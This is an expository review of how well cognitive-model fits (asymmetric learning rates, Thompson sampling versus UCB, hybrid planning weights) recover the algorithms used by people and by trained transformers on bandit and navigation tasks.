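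A simple case shows how this can happen when players see only their own results. After ten wins in a row, a Bayesian expects a machine to pay with probability 0.92, and one loss lowers this to 0.85. A learner with a fixed rate of 0.3 would drop from 0.99 to 0.69 and might well switch. Matching the Bayesian's small change would take a fixed rate of about 0.08 for bad surprises. The rate for good surprises can stay high, because another win on a machine that already looks nearly perfect changes the estimate little, whatever the rate. The fit then sets α₊ from the early trials, when the Bayesian learns fast, and α₋ from the later ones, when it learns slowly.

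Falling learning rates are a less convincing explanation for the α₊ of 0.86 that Schubert and colleagues found for Claude. A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior never moves its estimate more than a third of the way toward a new reward. Fitting the wrong formula could in principle give a higher rate than any the learner uses, but a tendency to repeat choices seems more likely to raise α₊ that much.

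Evidence from people is similar but inconclusive. In *Learning From Success or Failure?*, Harada (2020) had 113 students make 100 choices each from four decks of cards, two of which lost money on average. The two-rate model found a positivity bias even with a term for repetition. When Harada let both rates change over time, the difference between them disappeared. These rates rose after large surprises, whereas a Bayesian's fall steadily. But Harada's statistical tests didn't consistently favor changing rates. Harada concluded that the students used both kinds of learning, in proportions that varied between students, so the data don't show that the asymmetry was an illusion.

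Godara also fitted four models to people's choices from Palminteri and colleagues' 2017 study. Lower scores are better in both columns.

| Model | Free parameters | Negative log-likelihood | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian learner | 1 | 9.5 | 22.1 |
| Two rates, confirming and disconfirming | 3 | 6.9 | 23.3 |
| One constant rate | 2 | 9.1 | 24.6 |
| Four separate rates | 5 | 6.1 | 28.2 |

The Bayesian learner has the best BIC, but the models with unequal rates fit the choices more closely. With 24 trials per fit, each extra parameter carries a penalty of 3.2 points, and the order of the top two depends entirely on this penalty. The scores also vary widely between people, with standard deviations of 10 to 13 points. Godara suggests that a mixture of bias and falling rates may describe people better, and doesn't conclude that they are Bayesian.

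Researchers have explained the data from this one study by confirmation bias, by repetition and by falling learning rates. Sugawara and Katahira did not include falling rates in the models they compared, and Godara did not include repetition. Model fits to a transformer's choices would need to include all three as candidates.

### Can asymmetry be worth having?

Work that doesn't depend on fitting supports Schubert and colleagues' claim that asymmetry is rational. In *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024) simulated the evolution of 1,000 players, each with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, an inverse temperature and a choice kernel. In each generation, they removed the 5% who had chosen the better machine least often and duplicated the best 5%. After 200 generations, they checked which parameter values had survived. They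 repeated this process 100 times for each task.

When machines kept the same payoff rates, a higher learning rate for good surprises evolved in every run of nearly every task. One exception was a task with generous machines that paid 45% and 95% of the time, where this bias evolved in only 36% of runs. The bias never evolved when the good and bad machines swapped places 31 times in 160 trials. Repetition evolved less consistently. Hoxha and colleagues think a positivity bias helps because it pushes the values of the two machines further apart, which protects a good choice against an unlucky result. They also cite a meta-analysis that found evidence of both asymmetry and repetition in nine sets of human data.

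The asymmetric players in these simulations competed only against others whose learning rates stayed constant within a task, so none could learn quickly at first and then slow down, as a Bayesian does. The results therefore show that unequal rates are often better than equal ones when the rates can't change. Godara suggests that this restriction explains why confirmation bias looked advantageous in earlier simulations. A transformer doesn't have this restriction, because it receives the full record and can count how often it has played each machine, so training one to collect reward doesn't have to lead to unequal rates.

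### Predictions for transformers with a known source

Distillation lets researchers separate the possible causes because they decide what the source algorithm contains. If they distilled a transformer from a Bayesian learner with a softmax choice rule, a correct fit would show symmetric updating and no habit of repetition. If the network matched its source and the two-rate model still returned a much higher α₊ than α₋, falling learning rates would be the likely cause. The researchers could then add a choice kernel to the source, train a second network and measure how much the false asymmetry grew.

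For the network that Wu and colleagues distilled from UCB, the error should be in the opposite direction. UCB weights wins and losses equally in its averages, but its bonus favors machines it has played less, which is the opposite of a habit. A two-rate model can imitate this by making α₋ larger than α₊, so that playing a machine makes it look worse. With rates of 0.2 for good surprises and 0.5 for bad ones, a machine that pays half the time settles at a value of 0.29. The two-rate model would probably make the network look pessimistic. The network's choice probabilities are within 0.01 of UCB's on average, so the pessimism could hardly come from the network itself.

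## Can a fit tell Thompson sampling, uncertainty bonuses and noise apart?

A player who picks the machine with the lower estimated value may be drawing at random from their beliefs (Thompson sampling), following a bonus for uncertainty (UCB), or making a mistake. A softmax model can account for all three only through its inverse temperature. If a transformer does Thompson sampling, a softmax fit will show noise that falls as the transformer learns. If it follows UCB, the fit will show heavy noise even though its choices may have almost none. Psychologists have a regression that separates these strategies, but it can give wrong answers when the researcher misjudges what the transformer is uncertain about.

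### Thompson sampling and the inverse temperature

Suppose a learner's belief about machine A's average payoff is a normal distribution with mean m(A) and standard deviation s(A), and likewise for B. Thompson sampling compares one draw from each distribution, and the difference between two independent normal draws is also normal. Its mean is V = m(A) − m(B), and its standard deviation is the total uncertainty, TU = √(s(A)² + s(B)²). The learner plays A whenever the difference is above zero, so

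P(A) = Φ(V/TU)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

When the value difference is 0.2 and both standard deviations are 0.3, TU is 0.42 and the learner plays A with probability 0.68. A softmax gives the same probability when its inverse temperature is 3.8. If both standard deviations are 0.1 instead, that probability rises to 0.92 and the matching inverse temperature is 12.3. The inverse temperature rises because the learner is more certain, while the values and the choice rule stay the same.

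This change doesn't take long. In Lee and colleagues' main bandit task, the reward noise had a standard deviation of 0.3. For a learner with no prior knowledge, the estimate of each machine's mean reward would have a standard deviation of 0.3 after one play and 0.1 after nine. A researcher who fitted early and late trials separately would find that the inverse temperature had tripled, and might report that the player had become less noisy. Fitting one inverse temperature to equal numbers of early and late choices would give 7.0. That model predicts A with probability 0.80 throughout, which is 12 percentage points too high early on and 12 too low later.

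Letting the inverse temperature rise with the trial number would not solve the problem. After 50 plays of each machine, the matching inverse temperature for the same value difference is about 39. After the same number of trials split into 99 plays of A and one of B, it is only 5.4, because the learner still knows little about B. *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* describes the uncertainty in Thompson sampling as a more refined version of a decision temperature. It is more refined because it depends on how often the learner has played each machine.

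### UCB choices that look like errors

This example uses the version of UCB that Wu and colleagues distilled, with two machines instead of four and a strict choice of the highest score. After 12 plays of A with an average reward of 0.6 and four plays of B with an average of 0.4, A's score is 0.60 + 0.73 = 1.33 and B's is 0.40 + 1.26 = 1.66, so UCB plays B. A softmax over the average rewards gives B a probability below one half at any positive inverse temperature, and only 0.27 at an inverse temperature of 5. The fit can make such choices more probable only by lowering the inverse temperature.

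These choices are frequent because UCB keeps returning to the machine it has played less. If the averages stay at 0.6 and 0.4, about 39% of the first 16 plays go to B. A softmax player with an inverse temperature of 2.2 would choose B just as often. The fit would therefore describe a very noisy learner, with a log-likelihood only about 3% better than a coin flip's, even though past trials determined every choice.

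Adding a UCB model to the candidate set helps, even in the softened form that researchers usually fit. In *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth*, the UCB model has a fixed amount of randomness, whereas the Thompson sampling model's randomness grows with total uncertainty. The fixed amount can be close to zero, so the UCB model could describe a strict UCB learner well.

Wu and colleagues' distilled network was an average distance of 0.009 from its source. If the source always chose a single machine, the network gave the other three a combined probability of only 0.009 on average. But the source may not always have chosen a single machine, because the untrained networks were only 0.49 away from it. A network whose choices were unrelated to UCB's would average 0.75 from a rule that always picks one of four machines. The researchers may have softened the rule or split the probability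 between tied machines, and ties are common after a few rewards of 0 or 1. Some of the network's randomness may therefore be real, and an experimenter should check its probabilities before judging how much noise a fit ought to find.

### A regression that separates the strategies

Tomov and colleagues' brain-scanning study used a regression that the psychologist Samuel Gershman published in 2018. It sets P(A), the probability of choosing A, to Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU), where V is the value difference, RU is the relative uncertainty s(A) − s(B), and TU is the total uncertainty. On a graph of P(A) against V, UCB's bonus moves the whole curve sideways, so the learner prefers the less familiar machine when the two values are equal. Thompson sampling leaves the curve centered but makes it flatter when total uncertainty is high. For a softmax learner, uncertainty affects neither the position nor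 the slope.

Tomov and colleagues designed their task to test these effects separately. They labeled each machine safe if it paid the same amount throughout a block of trials, or risky if its payoff varied. Swapping which of the two machines was risky reversed relative uncertainty without changing total uncertainty. Total uncertainty was higher with two risky machines than with two safe ones, while relative uncertainty was the same.

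People clearly leaned toward the risky machine, as UCB predicts. Their curve was also flatter with two risky machines, as Thompson sampling predicts, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.07). In the trial-by-trial regression, the weights were w₁ = 0.166, w₂ = 0.175 and w₃ = 0.005, all significantly above zero. An exact Thompson sampler would have weights of 0, 0 and 1, because the formula then reduces to Φ(V/TU). People's w₃ was 200 times smaller than that. A significant w₃ therefore shows that total uncertainty affects a person's choices, but doesn't show that the person is close to a Thompson sampler.

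The expected weights for perfectly trained transformers follow from the formulas. The table gives these derived values for two machines, assuming the researcher calculates V, RU and TU correctly. They are not measurements from trained networks.

| Ideal transformer | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled from a softmax over average rewards, inverse temperature β | about β/1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision-pretrained, with normally distributed beliefs | 0 | 0 | 1 |
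| Distilled from UCB with a bonus of b standard deviations | unlimited | b × w₁ | 0 |

UCB's choices are deterministic, so doubling both weights always makes the observed choices more probable, and the fitted weights grow without limit. Only the ratio w₂/w₁ is meaningful, and it gives the size of the bonus. A real network's small errors would keep the weights finite.

Wu and colleagues' version of UCB doesn't quite fit the formula, because the number of standard deviations in its bonus varies. For a machine that pays half the time, the bonus is about 3.8 standard deviations after four plays in total and 5.0 after 16. A regression with a single w₂ would mispredict some close decisions, which would then be counted as noise. LinUCB, which Lin and colleagues distilled, should be easier to recover, because its bonus is a fixed multiple of the standard deviation that a learner with normally distributed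 beliefs would have.

The regression also works for only two machines, but most of the trained transformers played with four, five or ten. The noradrenaline study used three machines and calculated the probability that one machine's draw beats both others. The same method works for more machines, but the calculation is harder.

### Where the regression goes wrong

Chen and colleagues' tests showed that real decision-pretrained transformers depart from Thompson sampling, and these transformers may be greedier. *In-Context Curiosity* (2025), which proposes a different training method, describes standard decision-pretrained transformers as lacking exploration on bandit tasks. The fitted regression weights depend on how the network is greedy. For the earlier example, with a value difference of 0.2 and standard deviations of 0.3 or 0.1, the next table gives the weights that reproduce both probabilities.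 In every row, w₂ is zero.

| Player | P(A), s = 0.3 | P(A), s = 0.1 | w₁ | w₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Thompson sampling | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0 | 1 |
| Thompson sampling with squared, rescaled probabilities | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Higher-valued machine half the time, otherwise Thompson sampling | 0.84 | 0.96 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Softmax, inverse temperature 7 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4.2 | 0 |

An experimenter could produce the second row by running a perfect decision-pretrained transformer at a sampling temperature of 0.5. The third row looks like a mixture of softmax and Thompson sampling, although no softmax is involved. In both cases the regression describes the choice probabilities, but its weights don't show which components the network contains.

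A simple comparison between exact Thompson sampling and softmax would be more misleading. For the player in the third row, the best-fitting softmax has an inverse temperature of 11 and predicts A with probability 0.90 in both situations. Over 200 choices split equally between the two situations, this softmax would on average have a better BIC than exact Thompson sampling, even after the penalty for its extra parameter. A researcher would conclude that uncertainty has no effect on this player, even though half of the player's choices come from Thompson sampling.

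The regression can assign the wrong weights even to an exact Thompson sampler if the sampler's beliefs are not normally distributed. Suppose machines pay 0 or 1 and all payoff rates are equally likely beforehand. One machine has paid on both of its two plays, and the other has paid on 29 of 38. The expected payoff rate is 0.75 for both, but Thompson sampling chooses the less familiar machine 57% of the time. If wins and misses are swapped, the expected rate is 0.25 for both, and it chooses the less familiar machine 43% of the time. The regression would therefore tend to show a small uncertainty bonus when machines pay often and an aversion to uncertainty when they pay rarely. The sampler has neither, and the effect arises because its beliefs are skewed.

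Linear bandits cause a different error, because the learner's beliefs about the options are correlated. Suppose the beliefs about two options each have a standard deviation of 0.3, and their correlation is 0.8. The standard deviation of the difference is then 0.19, instead of the 0.42 it would be without the correlation, and Thompson sampling chooses the better-looking option with probability 0.85. A researcher who ignored the correlation when calculating TU would get a w₃ of 2.2 and call the network greedy.

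The value difference can also be wrong. Tomov and colleagues took their estimates from an ideal observer, a model that learns as well as the evidence allows. A transformer distilled from a Rescorla-Wagner learner doesn't use those values. Suppose the learner has a learning rate of 0.1 and starts each machine at 0, and both machines have paid 0.5 on every play. After one play of A and nine of B, its values are 0.05 for A and 0.31 for B. It therefore prefers B, the more familiar machine, and the regression would give a negative w₂. If the learner started each machine at 1, the values would be 0.95 and 0.69, and the regression would wrongly indicate an uncertainty bonus. The learner ignores uncertainty in both cases, and the result comes entirely from its starting values.

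### How much of the noise is real?

In an ordinary bandit task, players usually choose the better machine more often, so it also becomes the more familiar one, and the effects of value and uncertainty are hard to separate. The Horizon Task avoids this problem by fixing the first four choices of every game. The player must choose each of two machines twice, or one of them once and the other three times, and then gets one or six free choices. Exploring is useful only if there are choices left afterward, so psychologists compare the first free choice in short and long games. In long games, people choose the less familiar machine more often, and their choices are also more variable. Psychologists call the extra variability random exploration.

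Some of this variability could be a regular pattern that the usual model misses. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, tested this with 169,376 games played by 1,392 people. Their baseline was the standard logistic model:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(ΔR + αΔI + B) / η])

ΔR is the difference in average reward during the dictated choices. ΔI is 1 if machine A is less familiar, −1 if machine B is, and 0 if the player has seen both equally often. α is the bonus for the less familiar machine, not a learning rate. The parameter B is a preference for one side, and η is decision noise, which acts as a temperature.

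The researchers also trained seven types of neural network, including a transformer, to predict the same choices. If long games contained more hidden structure, the networks should have improved predictions most in those games, narrowing the gap in fit between long and short games. They measured fit on held-out games with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that uses only how often people choose each side and 1 for a model that predicts every choice with certainty. The logistic model scored 0.217, and the networks scored between 0.312 and 0.385.

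The networks also received the player's identity as input, which seems to account for most of the improvement. The table gives average accuracy on the first free choice.

| Model | Short games | Long games |
|---|---|---|
| One logistic model for everyone | 80.7% | 73.2% |
| Networks without the player's identity | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Separate logistic model for each person | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Networks with the player's identity | 81.9% | 75.9% |

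Without the identities, the networks were hardly more accurate than a single logistic model for everyone, so their extra flexibility captured little in the dictated choices and rewards that the simple formula missed. With the identities, the networks could combine what they learned about one person with patterns from the others, whereas a separate logistic model for each person had only about 50 training games per game length.

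Long games remained harder to predict in every analysis, including those that used only each person's first game or carried information over from earlier games. Luo and colleagues conclude that random exploration is substantially random, and that the extra variability doesn't come entirely from using models that are too simple. They say the remaining gap doesn't prove that the choices are irreducibly random, because they didn't measure gaze, attention or arousal, any of which could affect choices systematically.

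This result is evidence against a deterministic rule like UCB being the source of the extra variability, since a flexible network should have learned such a rule and predicted its choices. But it can't distinguish Thompson sampling from softmax noise, because a random draw from a person's beliefs is as unpredictable as a slip of the finger, and both limit how accurately any network can predict choices.

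When the player is a transformer, an experimenter can calculate the highest possible score, because the network's own probabilities show how random each choice is. For the exact Thompson sampler in the earlier example, with equal numbers of choices at each level of certainty, the highest possible pseudo-R² is 0.35, and the best softmax scores 0.28. Most of the variation that the softmax leaves unexplained is real randomness, and the other 0.07 is structure that it fails to capture. For the strict UCB learner, the highest possible score is 1, and the softmax scores about 0.03. An experimenter therefore can't infer much about a player's randomness from a low score without knowing the highest possible score.

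The usual Horizon Task comparison could also miss exploration altogether. Neither Thompson sampling nor UCB uses the number of choices left, so an ideal transformer trained to follow either one would make its first free choice the same way in short and long games. A psychologist would report no random exploration, even for a transformer whose choices are random because it samples from its beliefs. Other kinds of training can make a network sensitive to the number of choices left. Wu and colleagues also trained networks on the planner's hidden-target task with rewards instead of distillation. When the number of remaining tool calls rose from two to four, the choice probabilities shifted by 0.187 in networks rewarded for the final outcome, but by only 0.021 in networks rewarded for immediate progress.

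## What would a fit say of a transformer that neither stores values nor plans?

In a bandit task, one choice leads straight to a reward. When a task takes several choices, psychologists usually ask whether a person repeats what has worked before or plans ahead. They fit a model that mixes the two strategies and treat the fitted weight as the share of planning. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From memories to maps*, trained a transformer on navigation tasks, examined its internals, and concluded that it uses neither strategy. If they are right, fitting the mixed model to the transformer's choices would still return a weight, but that weight would not measure how much it plans.

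### Stored values, planning and the hybrid model

A model-free learner stores a value for each action in each state and adjusts that value after each result. Q-learning works this way, and so does the Rescorla-Wagner model in a bandit task. The learner doesn't need to know which state an action leads to, only how well the action has turned out. A model-based learner has a map of the task that gives the state each action leads to and the reward in each state. Before choosing, it searches the map for the action that should lead to the most reward. Searching takes more computation than looking up a stored value, but a planner can adapt at once when a reward moves, whereas stored values change only with new experience.

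In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a "two-step task" to tell these strategies apart. A person first chooses between two options, A and B. Option A usually leads to state a (70% of the time) and otherwise to state b, and option B does the reverse. In either state, the person makes a second choice, which may pay money. The chances of payment drift slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

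The informative trials are those in which a rare transition leads to a reward. Leaving out the second choice, suppose a learner values state a at 0.6 and state b at 0.4. A planner then values option A at 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54 and option B at 0.46. It chooses A, lands in b through the rare transition, and gets a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of b rises to 0.7, which makes A worth 0.63 and B worth 0.67. The planner switches to B because B is more likely to lead to b. A model-free learner that starts from the same 0.54 and 0.46 credits the reward to the option it chose, so its value for A rises to 0.77 and it stays with A.

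The hybrid model runs both learners side by side and averages their values. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* writes the average for each first choice as

Q = w Q(model-based) + (1 − w) Q(model-free)

and a softmax turns the averages into choice probabilities. A weight w of 1 means pure planning and a weight of 0 means pure reliance on stored values. In the example, the hybrid prefers B only if w is above 0.89. The model-free half also has a parameter λ, which sets how much of the final reward goes directly to the first choice. At λ = 0, the first choice learns only from the stored value of the state it led to.

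Daw and colleagues fitted this model to 17 people, who each made about 200 first choices. The median w was 0.39, and the hybrid fit better overall than either strategy alone. In brain scans of the participants, prediction-error signals in the ventral striatum, a region previously linked to model-free learning, reflected both model-free and model-based values. The signals reflected model-based values more strongly in people with a higher fitted w. The brain data therefore gave the weight some support beyond the choices. But in both the behavioral and the brain analysis, Daw and colleagues assumed that the right description lies somewhere between the two strategies.

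### Angles and tagged memories

Fang and Rajan used decision pretraining to train a three-layer transformer on two families of tasks, five-by-five grids and tree-shaped mazes modeled on rodent experiments. The sensory stimuli differed between environments, so the network had to work out each new layout from the record in its input. It adapted with much less experience than their Q-learning baseline.

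The network also took shortcuts. In over 60% of simulations, it reached the reward by a shorter route than any in its record, compared with 2% expected by chance. Since the psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments on rats in the 1940s, researchers have treated shortcuts as a sign that an animal has a map and plans with it. Fang and Rajan tested this interpretation directly.

The researchers first tried to decode values, which a model-free learner would need to store, from the network's internal activity. The results did not support the idea that the network compares stored values. Even successful decoding would have been hard to interpret in a grid. If each move discounts a reward of 1 by a factor of 0.9, a square d moves from the reward has a value of 0.9 to the power d − 1, so any network that represents distance also contains the value in some form.

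To test for planning, they used attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the output, and attention masking, which stops the network from using chosen parts of its input. A planner that searches from square to square needs its memories of the squares between its position and the reward. The network's decisions did not depend on its memories in this way.

Fang and Rajan found a different strategy in each kind of task. In the grids, the network represents its own position and the reward in a common space and computes the angle from one to the other, which gives the direction to move. In the tree mazes, while processing the record, it tags the memories that lie on the path to the reward, then retrieves the tag for its current position at the decision. The network therefore does part of the computation before the decision and stores the result in its memories,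 but not as a table of action values.

A three-layer network may be too shallow to search. If each layer extended a search by one move, three layers would cover three moves, but crossing the grid from corner to corner takes eight. Fang and Rajan also examined a six-layer network and reached the same conclusion. That makes depth a less likely explanation, although at one move per layer, six layers would still not cover the longest routes.

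Whether tagging counts as planning depends partly on the definition. Daw and colleagues define model-based learning by its reasoning through the sequence of states, so working out which memories lie on the path to a reward could count as planning done in advance. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, require a model that predicts the next state from the chosen action, which neither the angle nor the tags provide at the moment of choice. By their definition, a high w would correctly reflect the network's sensitivity to the layout but misdescribe how the network chooses.

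### Where the weight would land

Fang and Rajan did not fit a hybrid model to their network, so what follows is an inference from the strategies they found. Suppose the reward is two squares east of the network. The record contains only one route from the network's position to the reward, an eight-move loop that starts with a move west and passes through the north of the grid. The table gives the values of a first move east and a first move west for three learners, with a discount of 0.9 per move. The Q-learner has repeated its updates enough times for the reward's value to reach the start of the route.

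| Learner | East (shortcut) | West (recorded route) |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0 | 0.48 |
| Planner with the full map | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Planner with only the recorded moves | 0 | 0.48 |

A network that computes the angle goes east. If the planning half of the hybrid has the full map, the hybrid prefers east only when w is above 0.74, so each shortcut pushes the fitted weight toward planning. A network that went east only 60% of the time would get a weight of about 0.80 if the inverse temperature were 10 and these were the only two moves. A researcher would read that as 80% planning and 20% habit, when the network might instead be computing the angle with some error.

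The result changes if the planner knows only the moves in the record. Both halves of the hybrid then prefer west by the same amount, so w has no effect on the prediction, and the fit can only treat a move east as noise. Fits to people avoid this problem because researchers tell participants how the two-step task works and give the model's planner the true transition probabilities. A transformer in a new maze receives no such instructions, so the researcher has to decide how much of the map to give the planner. That decision could determine whether the network appears to be planning or making mistakes.

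With the full map, an angle-following network could reach the reward in as few moves as a planner. In an open grid, moving along the axis where the reward is farther away always shortens the distance, so a player who does this always takes a shortest route. The network and the planner can differ only where there is more than one best move. If the reward is three squares east and one north, east and north are equally good moves for a planner, but the angle-following network goes east. This happens in 280 of the 600 combinations of position and reward in a five-by-five grid. The hybrid would give the two moves equal probability and treat a steady preference for one of them as chance.

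The network might not show even this preference. If the training labels were drawn at random from equally good moves, a perfectly trained network would also choose among those moves at random. Its choice probabilities would then match a planner's at every square, and w = 1 would be correct at the policy level. More choices in open grids would not reveal the error at the state level.

Shortcuts can't affect the fit in a tree maze, because there is only one direct route between any two places. The weight w would instead depend on how fast the model-free half can learn. Suppose the record contains a single five-move trip to the reward. With λ = 0 and all values starting at zero, one pass through the record gives a value only to the last move, so the model-free half would choose at random at the four earlier places. A network that reads its tags would choose correctly at all five, and the fit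 would favor planning. With λ = 1, one pass gives some value to every move on the trip, and the model-free half predicts the same choices as the planner, so we could learn little about the network from the estimate of w.

Other strategies also fall between the two ends of the scale. One is the successor representation, in which a learner stores how often it expects to visit each later state from its current one. Writing M(s, s′) for the expected discounted visits to s′ and R(s′) for the reward there, the value of a state is

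V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

summed over all states s′. If a reward changes, the values change with it immediately, without any search. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* proposes that the brain could learn M through ordinary prediction errors and so produce behavior that looks model-based. Fang and Rajan's network is a different case again, but a hybrid fit would have to place both on the same line.

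### Simulated learners that a fit mistakes for planners

Akam and colleagues' simulations come closest to a direct test of this kind of error. They used a simplified two-step task in which common transitions happened 80% of the time and each second-step state had only one action. One state was rewarded with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials.

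One of their simulated learners, the latent-state agent, estimates which of the two states is currently the good one and updates this belief by Bayes' rule. It then follows a fixed habit, choosing A if the good state is probably a and B if it is probably b. Although it never looks ahead, after a reward in b it becomes more likely to choose B whichever option led there, just as a planner would.

The researchers fit several models to ten runs of 10,000 trials from this agent. The model-based learner fit better than both model-free learners (λ = 0 and λ = 1). A researcher who compared only these three models would have reported that the agent plans. When the latent-state model was included, it fit best. The differences in fit were small, however, and the people in Daw and colleagues' experiment completed only about 200 trials each.

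Even a model-free learner can look like a planner in the simplified task. To detect planning, psychologists often check whether a reward makes people repeat their first choice after common transitions but switch after rare ones. Akam and colleagues' model-free learner with λ = 1 showed a similar pattern even though it ignored transitions. Its values were further apart before trials on which it chose the better option, and those trials were also more likely to end in a common transition and a reward. Adding a term to the analysis for whether the previous choice was correct removed the false effect. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* reports that small changes to the task can alter the patterns that model-free learners and planners produce.

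### Earlier claims that trained networks plan

Fang and Rajan contrast their findings with earlier work that inferred planning from behavior. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained recurrent networks on many related tasks to maximize reward, much as in RL². The training algorithm was model-free, but on a two-step task the trained network showed what they called a "perfectly model-based profile". They noted that other interpretations were possible, citing Akam and colleagues.

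Their version of the task makes such an interpretation plausible because the transition probabilities were the same in every episode and only the identity of the good state changed. The good state gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. One reward in the first state therefore raises the probability that it is the good one from 0.5 to 0.9, and a missed reward in the second state does the same. The network could play well by keeping a running count of the results that favor each state and choosing the option that usually leads to the state with the higher count. This is the latent-state strategy, and it would produce the reported profile without any search. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, a later experiment on the brain, occasionally reversed the transition probabilities to stop subjects from relying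 on such habits.

Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Been There, Done That*, gave a similar network a long-term memory for retrieving its earlier internal states when a familiar cue returned. They tested it on a two-step task with recurring cues and described its behavior as episodic model-based control, meaning planning that draws on particular remembered events. Retrieving stored results could also explain this behavior, since the memory was designed to let the network resume where it had left off.

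*What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) supports the simpler account. In its experiments, the network's activity acted as a belief about which task it was facing, and the paper offers this as an explanation of the model-based behavior in the 2016 study. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) nevertheless keeps the original interpretation, listing "model-based" behavior on the two-step task among the findings that such networks explain. It also describes a newer recurrent model that does something closer to planning, because it updates its policy using imagined experience from a learned model of the environment.

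### Networks that do plan

Other tasks and architectures may therefore produce real planners, and there is good evidence for at least one. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the puzzle game Sokoban by model-free training. The player pushes boxes onto targets, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so looking ahead helps.

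The researchers found plans in the network's internal activity and watched them form. When they altered these plans, the network's behavior changed accordingly. The plans emerged during training around when the network began to benefit from extra computation before moving. The planning process resembled a search that works forward and backward at once. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) further describes the planning mechanism in a recurrent Sokoban player. A hybrid fit that returned a weight near 1 for such a network would be correct, but a network that computes angles might get the same weight.

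A transformer's training data seem to affect which strategy it develops. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model, on four-by-four grids whose squares had arbitrary names. One network learned to predict the next step of random walks. Its middle layers developed a map, from which a linear probe could read each square's coordinates. The network still completed loops of four to 12 steps perfectly when the researchers erased its internal record of past directions at the eighth of its 12 layers or later, but it nearly always failed when they erased the record in the early layers. By the eighth layer, it had evidently combined the moves into a position and no longer needed the record.

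Two other networks learned to produce the shortest path between two squares. Both kept depending on the recorded directions through all 12 layers, which the researchers interpret as continuous tracking of position without a stable map. The first, trained on walks that visited every square exactly once, was perfect on new walks of that kind but failed completely when the record had any other length. The second received further training on random walks of 10 to 50 steps and then found shortest paths over 97% of the time, but it still depended on the directions.

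These results agree with Fang and Rajan's that a transformer can navigate well without any visible search. They differ on what training for a goal produces. Fang and Rajan's network learned to predict the best action and still came to represent positions in a common space, whereas the two shortest-path networks did not form a clear map. Several differences between the tasks could explain this, including the arbitrary names and the training on complete walks. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explain the mechanism behind the shortest-path networks' failures. A hybrid fit with the full map would probably give the second of these networks a weight close to 1 on the random-walk records it trained on, just as it would for an angle-following network.

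## Which tests catch a wrong attribution?

A hybrid fit could give a planner and an angle-following network the same weight because the two make the same choices on most histories. An experimenter can tell such learners apart by testing the network on histories where they would choose differently.

### Histories on which the candidates disagree

A habit of repeating choices can be mistaken for unequal learning rates. Suppose one learner has no such habit and has the learning rates that Schubert and colleagues fitted to Claude, 0.86 for outcomes better than expected and 0.08 for outcomes worse than expected. A second learner has a rate of 0.5 for both, and its habit adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing the machine it played last. Both start with a value of 0.5 for each machine and choose using a softmax with an inverse temperature of 5. The experimenter gives them a record of one play of B followed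 by three plays of A, in which either all four plays pay or none do.

| Rewards in the record | P(A), unequal rates | P(A), habit |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

After four misses, the learner with unequal rates prefers B because A has failed more often, while the other learner still favors A because of its habit. The two learners differ by 0.29 on the first record and 0.10 on the second, or about 0.20 on average.

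Wu and colleagues call a set of histories separating at scale Δ if every pair of candidate models is at least Δ apart on it, in average total variation distance. Suppose a network is at most ε from one candidate. By the triangle inequality, it must be at least Δ − ε from every other candidate, so the first one is the unique nearest whenever Δ is greater than 2ε. If each measured distance can also be wrong by up to ζ, the condition becomes

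Δ > 2ε + 2ζ

If the separation is 0.20, the network is 0.06 from the correct candidate and the measurement error is 0.02, the right side is 0.16 and the condition holds. The measured distance is then at most 0.08 to the correct candidate and at least 0.12 to any other. If the network is instead 0.09 from the correct candidate, the right side rises to 0.22 and the condition fails. The measured distance could then be as large as 0.11 to the correct candidate and as small as 0.09 to a wrong one, so the ranking may still be correct but isn't guaranteed to be.

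An experimenter can calculate the distances exactly for a transformer on a fixed set of histories. Measurement error matters when those histories are a sample of the relevant ones, or when the experimenter has to estimate probabilities from choices, as with people.

Free parameters are a bigger problem, because the example above fixes the two learners' parameters but a fit can adjust them. With an inverse temperature of about 10, a learning rate of 0.42 for good surprises and a rate of 0 for bad ones, a learner without a habit chooses A with probabilities of 0.87 and 0.50 on the two records. The separation from the habit learner drops from 0.20 to less than 0.01. One solution is to fit all the models to ordinary play first, then search for new histories on which the fitted models disagree.

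The network also has to follow its source algorithm on the histories the experimenter picks, which may differ from its training records. If it behaves like the wrong candidate on a separating history, the experimenter should check what the source would have done there before concluding that the fit is wrong.

### Networks trained on different rewards

Wu and colleagues used separating histories on networks whose algorithm they had not supplied. The networks had learned the hidden-target task, with its six noisy tools, from rewards alone.

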